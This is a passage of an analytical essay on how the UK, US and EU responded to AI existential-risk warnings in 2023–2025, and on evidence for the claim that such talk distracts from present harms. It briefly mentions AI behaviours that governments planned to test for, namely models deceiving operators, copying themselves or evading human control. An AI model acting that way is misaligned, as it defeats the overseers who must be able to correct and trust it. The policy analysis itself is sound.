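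Existential risk comes up in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor AI risks across the economy. The government wrote that the team would also follow "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from general AI. It added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. People who worried about extinction welcomed even this brief mention. A researcher quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it.

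Seven months later Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and announced a state institute to test frontier models. Advances in AI explain little of this change, because GPT-4 came out before the white paper and no clearly stronger model appeared before the speech. The warnings had become more prominent, and Sunak had come to think Britain could gain by acting on them.

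### A taskforce with a new job

In April 2023 Sunak's government promised £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for building "sovereign" national capability, spreading AI through the economy and starting pilots in public services within six months. The government mentioned safety largely as a way to get businesses and the public to trust the technology enough to adopt it.

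On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The phrase comes from a joint statement, so it may have been the executives' as much as Sunak's. Six days later, all three executives signed the extinction statement. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, the New Statesman (2026) reported.

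Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) told the technology industry that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He added that the three companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research.

Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April calling for a slowdown in the race to what he called God-like AI. He would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and safety research was now a key focus, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures including the sale of his personal holdings in companies that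 built foundation models or safety tools for them. In an appeal for recruits, shared on the effective altruists' forum in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, Hogarth wrote that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". When the government announced the same money eight weeks earlier, it had presented it mainly as a way to get more people using AI.

When the taskforce became an institute in November, the science department kept the work on public services and national capability that had been the taskforce's original purpose (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

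Sunak was talking more about danger, but his government remained as reluctant to legislate after the summer of 2023 as it had been in its white paper. By the end of 2025, Britain still had no law specifically for frontier AI. Some observers had expected new laws. The law firm Stephenson Harwood told clients in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) that Sunak was moving from an innovation-first approach towards greater regulation.

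### The advisers and the prime minister

In September 2023 Politico Europe linked the change to advisers with ties to effective altruism, or at least sympathy for its concerns. Besides Hogarth, it named Matt Clifford, the chair of a government research agency, who advised on the taskforce and helped prepare the summit. In June Clifford had encouraged people at an effective altruism conference in London to look for government jobs if they cared about AI safety. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who joined the taskforce as a researcher, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy and called himself "EA-adjacent". Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of his doctoral students, had advised the science department since April. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that Jaan Tallinn's fund largely paid for, was about to start working for the department one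 day a week. Donors linked to the movement also funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations.

These ties were very different. A research grant from Open Philanthropy is a financial link, while Clifford's conference speech shows only that he thought he would find useful people there. The government disputed the movement's influence and said Clifford was not part of its core. Hogarth's essay shows that he feared superhuman AI, but that alone does not make him an effective altruist.

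The dates also limit how much the advisers' influence can explain. Clifford was already advising on the taskforce in April, when its job was to spread the use of AI. Hogarth, Krueger and the partner organisations all arrived after Sunak had announced the summit. They probably did a lot to shape what the taskforce studied, but much less to interest Sunak in the subject. Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER and identified as an effective altruist, told Politico Europe that existential-risk groups had petitioned the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) lists heightened concern about risks to society among the major developments since the white paper.

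Sunak had his own reasons to take up AI safety. Economic growth was one of his five stated priorities, and in his June speech he said that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. Britain was outside the EU and had no vote on the AI Act. The G7 had just started its own process on generative AI, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, but no government had yet made frontier safety its speciality. Britain was also home to DeepMind.

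Ambition explains why Sunak wanted to lead on something, but not why he chose the danger of losing control rather than, say, AI in medicine, where Britain also had a good claim to lead. That choice depended on other people. The executives he met in May made the danger sound credible, and Hogarth's team suggested much of what a government could do about it.

### Bletchley Park

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the extinction statement, then told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and added that some experts thought it would never materialise. He argued that leaders still had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were themselves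 giving the warning.

Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", so the state would learn to test their models. But he also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This position is coherent if the danger is some years away. It also left companies free to release whatever models they liked while the government studied them.

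On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The term "alignment" had until recently been used mostly in web forums and machine-learning papers, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States all endorsed a text that included it. The governments did not use the words "existential" or "extinction", and they called bias, privacy and fairness critically important in the paragraph before the one on frontier AI. They promised to share research and meet again, but accepted no enforceable duties.

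On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China backed joint work on safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions.

The lasting product was the AI Safety Institute. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted I. J. Good's advice that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The institute planned to test models for four things:

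- help they could give to criminals and weapon makers
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- weaknesses in their safeguards
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying themselves

The UK's AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for its release. The institute would also house the staff for an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio would lead the report, which Sunak had modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel.

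### Promises and forums in Washington

American officials heard the same warnings but addressed them as part of a wider programme. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers "such as bio, cyber", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). They also agreed to develop watermarks for AI-made images and to report flaws publicly, including effects on fairness, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) lists a further promise to prioritise research on discrimination and privacy.

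Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls these commitments a "bridge to government action".

Congress never made existential risk the focus of its AI policy. Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums for senators between September and December 2023. At the first, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg sat with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji. Most of the later forums covered subjects such as innovation, jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and only one, in December, had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators who worked with him, all of whom had taken on Horizon fellows, published a roadmap in which they asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and development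 and did not propose licensing.

### What Biden ordered

President Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered both sets of concerns.

| Concern | Main actions | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Reports on the training, security and testing of the largest models; reports on large computing clusters; tools to evaluate nuclear, biological and chemical threats | AI companies, cluster owners, Department of Energy |
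| Discrimination | Guidance on hiring, tenant screening and public benefits; coordinated enforcement of civil rights law | Departments including Justice, Labor and Housing |
| Labour | A study of effects on jobs; principles for employers who use AI | White House economists, Department of Labor |
| Privacy | A review of personal data that agencies buy; guidelines on techniques that protect privacy | White House budget office, federal standards agency |

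The clauses on catastrophic risk covered what Biden called dual-use foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. His examples included a model that makes biological weapons much easier for non-experts to build and one that can evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

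Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty to report applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also applied to any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to train a model that reached the main threshold. By outside estimates, no model had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order.

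Most of the subjects in Biden's order were present harms and economic policy, but the safety section made its most direct demands on AI developers. They had to tell the government what they were training and what their tests had found, whereas the clauses on discrimination, labour and privacy mostly gave work to federal agencies. This was partly because Congress had passed civil rights and labour laws long before, so agencies could explain how these applied to AI. No equivalent law covered a model that deceives its operators, so Biden had to find legal authority elsewhere.

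### Harris and the word "existential"

Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London two days after Biden signed the order, on the day the Bletchley summit opened. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-made biological weapons and huge cyberattacks could endanger humanity, and said such threats demanded global action. She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased face recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals.

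Harris used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom did. An injustice can ruin a person's life without ending the species, and if every grave harm is existential, the word no longer picks out the harms from which humanity would never recover. But she was not making a mistake about definitions, because she was challenging Sunak's choice to apply the summit's title to one kind of danger. She objected that whoever defines "safety" also decides who gets attention. Her definition of safety is close to the broad one that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended.

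She also announced an American AI Safety Institute, six days after Sunak promised the world's first. Washington evidently wanted to lead too, and could without adopting Sunak's narrower agenda.

### Brussels already had a law to write

On 13 September 2023, the day of Schumer's first forum, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament and said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. She proposed a global panel of experts like the one on climate. She also wanted Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act quickly, and she offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers.

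Her speech came late in the making of the law. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, so it was unclear how to treat a model that people can use for almost anything. In December 2022 the member states added provisions for general-purpose systems, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models. ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious to people who had no opinion about extinction.

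In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December the negotiators settled on two levels of obligations. Every maker of a general-purpose model must provide documentation and respect copyright. Makers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold and roughly the scale of GPT-4.

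Systemic risk means a large-scale risk that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term is much broader than existential risk. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists examples including weapons, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words that governments had agreed at Bletchley Park, so the summit influenced a binding law, though not a British one.

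### Securitisation and the policy window

Political scientists have two standard accounts that might explain these events. One is *securitisation*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when people successfully present it as one. A speaker with authority declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that normal politics would not allow.

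The speeches fit this account well, since the extinction statement put AI next to nuclear war and heads of government repeated it. The account is a poor fit for the measures that followed. Sunak told people not to worry and declined to legislate, and the EU passed its rules through the usual procedure, with lobbying and a late compromise. Biden came closest to an exceptional measure by basing the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But he used it to collect information and did not stop anyone from training or selling a model. In the theory's terms, politicians made a securitising move in 2023 and mostly did not complete it. The Trump administration's opaque restrictions on frontier models in 2026 were much more like exceptional measures.

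John Kingdon, an American political scientist, described the *policy window* in a 1984 study of how subjects reach the top of Washington's agenda. Problems, proposals and political motives usually develop separately. Specialists may work on a solution for years while nobody in power wants it. A window opens for a while when a problem becomes urgent, a workable proposal is available and a politician has a reason to act. People who have prepared can then push their proposal through.

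In Britain all three were present by June 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings supplied the problem, safety researchers had been developing tests for dangerous abilities, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead. The account also helps explain why the three capitals reacted differently. Each government attached the new fear to something it already had. Sunak had a funded taskforce whose purpose was not yet settled, Biden had years of work on civil rights and AI standards, and the EU had a law in the last stage of negotiation.

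Kingdon's theory is flexible enough to fit almost any decision after the event, so cases where one of its elements was missing are a better test. Licensing addressed a recognised problem and had a detailed proposal behind it, but it failed because no majority in Congress wanted it. Preventing extinction lacked a detailed proposal. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges a "dearth of mature ideas" for limiting that risk, even while arguing that it deserves attention. Governments therefore paid for research and tests, which were ready, and left the harder question of how to prevent extinction to later meetings. Kingdon's theory would predict both results. It is less helpful in explaining why so many politicians found the danger believable. Securitisation theory is more useful there because it examines who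 speaks and who listens.

### What was left by 2025

This policy window began to close within about a year. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies still promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. By November Hassabis was back in Downing Street as a guest at a meeting of Keir Starmer's new cabinet. The New Statesman reports that ministers agreed there on the commitment to AI that they later announced. The plan they published in January 2025 was mainly about growth.

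Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation, which Trump could make alone, removed the order's clauses on discrimination as well as those on catastrophe. Days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the duty to report ended with the order.

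The Paris summit of February 2025 was renamed the AI Action Summit. President Macron used it to announce investment, and the official themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Bengio's safety report was available to delegates but no longer central to the meeting. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

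Three days after the summit Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a retreat from safety, and Computing took it to mean a turn to cybersecurity and crime. However, the government's own documents suggest that the institute dropped bias rather than safety. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the UK government, announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that future risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. He left bias to other programmes in his department.

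So, fifteen months after Harris spoke in London about the full spectrum of AI risks, the institute gave up much of the second item on its original list and kept the fourth. Kyle's assurance that its work "won't change" is hard to reconcile with its founding plan, which made testing for bias, privacy harms and discrimination a priority. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interprets the change as a shift towards defence and national security, citing the institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory.

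The American institute changed similarly. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that regulators had used national security as a pretext. But he kept its tests of how much models could help hackers and makers of biological and chemical weapons. Politicians in both countries now found the word "safety" awkward, but the tests were useful to any government that worried about enemies.

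AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls the 2023 agreement on guardrails a "superficial consensus" that fell away as soon as power shifted. That description fits the speeches and the American order better than it fits the institutes, which by 2025 had specialists and working relations with the companies, both of which governments lacked in early 2023. By mid-2026 the British institute, the AI Security Institute, had moved to the centre of government as part of the Cabinet Office, and described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

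The EU adopted the safety framing more deeply than London or Washington did, although the framing had never dominated in Brussels. The duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of the most powerful models took effect in August 2025, but the Act delayed fines for another year. A code of practice, drafted by experts to help companies comply, names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet the Act's duties.

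## Did existential risk crowd out attention to present harms?

In 2023, many people in the AI ethics community made the *distraction claim*, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. When the British institute dropped its work on bias in 2025, these critics could say they had predicted it. The claim is true only if existential risk took up a good deal of attention and that attention came from present harms. It could instead have come from subjects unrelated to AI.

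### How prominent was extinction in the news?

A June 2023 editorial in Nature, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, complained of "doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". Researchers' later counts of what news outlets were publishing do not support the word "dominating".

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Software labelled 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each describes. For example, if a sentence says that artists warned people against AI-made images, the software records a warning, who gave it and what it was about. The researchers then picked out the situations that involve danger.

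The share of articles with at least one sentence about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people read 400 of these sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences about very broad or unspecified threats, which would probably include most talk of extinction, rose from about 15 to about 29 percent.

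Total coverage grew much more than any of these shares. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, so articles mentioning danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. With that much growth, articles about fraud or bias can become more numerous even as a new subject takes a larger share of coverage. The growth may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones. Their sample also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all the reaction to the statement.

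Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Sweden ought to be a good place to find the safety framing, since Max Tegmark is Swedish and the national media sometimes use him as an expert. They found 74 articles that were really about AI and classified each by its main argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risk, meaning concrete, present problems, and 11 were about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential ones. The other 32 did not make risk their main argument. From January 2023, articles on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk increased more modestly.

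In this sample, no politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had taken a side by co-writing a February 2023 article whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a colleague classified that article.

The widest count is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used an OpenAI model to find the 12,385 articles that reported harmful effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. One article could fall into several categories. People also sorted a sample of 300 effects, and the model's sorting mostly matched theirs.

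Of the American articles, 37.3 percent reported social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20.2 percent discrimination or toxic content. Extinction was part of a broader category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which accounted for 20.0 percent. That category's share was highest in Israel, at 21.4 percent. But it also includes chatbots with easily broken safeguards, so extinction alone must have had a smaller share. Within the category, right-leaning American outlets focused more on catastrophe and loss of control, and left-leaning ones more on unreliable products.

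These shares are averages over nearly three years, so a peak in the spring of 2023 would not show up in them. The two English-language studies also could not include paywalled articles, so they missed much of the New York Times and the Washington Post. Officials read those papers, so they may have seen more about extinction than the general public did.

A subject can also shape a debate without getting much newspaper coverage. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 57 interviews, held in 2021 and 2023, with people who work in AI. They conclude that people argue about AI along three main lines: how developers should build it, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use it, particularly whether to slow it down or speed it up. The pause letter had brought that last question to a worldwide audience.

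"Dominated" is therefore wrong for the news as a whole, but it better describes some of the leaders' meetings. At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one was about harm to society.

### What the critics said

The complaint slightly predates the extinction statement. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's resignation by asking people to notice when somebody presents science fiction as science, and to concentrate on today's problems. They pointed out that experts had been warning about these problems for many years.

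Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, put it more strongly that June: "A fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. Meyer (2023) heard her speak at a Berlin festival the same month. In *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, he regarded her position as one of at least three extreme ones competing to define the subject, along with the view that AI imperils civilisation.

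Nature's editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other to develop AI, which brought investment to technology firms and weakened the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists run the conversation. It ended by calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks. Such stories could distract from those risks even if no company intended them to. Some of the people who called existential risk a distraction worked in the industry, including Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs.

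Few critics explained how the distraction would happen. Blake Richards, a researcher at McGill University, and three co-authors tried to explain it in the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so everyone ends up looking at the same thing. They mostly worried, though, that AI would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

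Suresh Venkatasubramanian applied the idea of limited attention to Congress, telling Politico that people sensed they had only "one shot" before it lost interest in the subject. If he was right, Congress would pass one law on AI and move on, even though it could in principle deal with two problems. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Analysts can do both, but that doesn't address the concern that Congress would act only once.

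Deborah Raji worried that lawmakers would choose the wrong remedies, such as licensing. People often confuse this with the worry that they would neglect present harms, but lawmakers could choose badly even if they spent more time on AI than ever. She told Politico that the focus on existential danger would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

### Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price was another founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had a stake in the argument. He answered *Nature* within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and at more length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The later title is his slogan for a rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

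Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals, but managers overruled them. NASA managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put it at about one in 100. Price thinks the standard for a danger to the whole species should be at least as strict as in commercial aviation, where he counts about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By comparison, in a 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

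Price argues that the two sides therefore have different burdens of proof. Someone who wants others to take the risk seriously needs to show only that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain. He thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He considers the objection that a big enough imaginary disaster would then justify stopping anything. He accepts that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

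This is a good answer to Nature's dismissal of the risk, but only a partial answer to the distraction claim. Price's rule against ignoring a danger does not settle how much time a parliament should spend on it, or whether a government should begin with frontier models or with hiring software. The 2016 White House report arguably followed the rule, since it acknowledged superintelligence, proposed some research and spent most of its pages on other things.

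Price also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, especially since responsible regulation has to deal with both. Brauner and Chan went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for TIME, arguing that solving AI's current problems could help prevent threats of extinction. Where that is true, there is less to fight over. Audits by outsiders are likely to help with both kinds of risk, though removing racial slurs from training data is less likely to.

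### What the headlines did to readers

The most careful test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

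They showed one group of participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about AI's present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

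If the distraction claim holds for readers, people who saw headlines about existential risk should rate present harms lower than people who saw no headlines. The table shows the differences between these two groups. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

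| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
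| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

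One result does suggest some crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Five headlines about the end of humanity may make a biased hiring tool seem less serious. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the difference was slightly positive. But that experiment had no British participants, and each person rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random, as in the second. The result was probably due to chance, but a small effect of this kind remains possible.

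Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the two about equal in impact. That is strange if they took "existential" to mean that everyone dies, and suggests that many did not picture existential harm very concretely.

Rating scales also let participants give everything a nine, while the distraction claim is about having to choose, as an editor does when filling a front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their published test on the ratings. They also measured people's answers after a single set of headlines, while the critics were worried about months of coverage.

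### Extinction as a campaign message

Some people who fear extinction have come to doubt that talking about it moves the public. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more of the public to demand rules for AI. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to test poorly.

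The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs scored highest on average, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

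The method only compares messages with each other, so a last-place result doesn't show whether a warning about extinction moves people a little or not at all. But a British trial found a similar pattern. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and campaigning, reported on 3,467 adults who had read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest.

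In June 2025, Seismic had also polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. When people named important problems without prompting, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

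Other polls seem to contradict this. Meyer wrote in June 2023 that the vast majority of Americans saw AI as an existential threat. But people can agree with a pollster that something is dangerous without much thought, and may hardly think about it again. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the test compared messages and did not examine why some failed. People may also doubt that the danger is real.

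Existential risk interests the public so little that it is unlikely to have reduced public concern for jobs or children. The AI issue that brought Americans to local meetings in 2026 was data centres. A Gallup poll that May found seven in ten opposed having one near them.

This evidence does not rule out that the safety framing distracted governments. Trippenbach and colleagues note that officials and organised interests largely decide what happens to an issue when the public does not much care about it. This was the case in 2023, so the attention of a few hundred officials mattered more than that of 10,800 survey participants.

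### Taking the claim apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction claim as a formal argument. Most of them are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. On their reading, critics think that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
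- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long had a strong voice in policy, and in industries such as tobacco they used it to play down risks. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which shows a company worried about present embarrassment rather than one steering people's attention towards the future. On the fourth effect, they cite Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who in 2024 signed several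 bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

They conclude that the evidence mostly does not support the claim, but concede there may be some trade-offs, for instance over how much effort to put into cleaning up training data.

Their analysis is useful because it shows how many separate things have to be true for the distraction claim to hold. But the four effects leave out the simplest version of the argument, Venkatasubramanian's, which requires only that a legislature has little time, with no hype or scheming executives. Swoboda and colleagues respond to that version mainly by observing that one subject can gain attention without another losing it. That is correct, but it leaves open whether this was the case in Washington in 2023. Similarly, in the Californian example, Newsom's veto shows that concern about catastrophe did not win, but the distraction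 claim is about the time legislators spent on the bill before he vetoed it.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a late 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety community. He was one of the first to look for evidence instead of asserting an answer, and he found five kinds of evidence.

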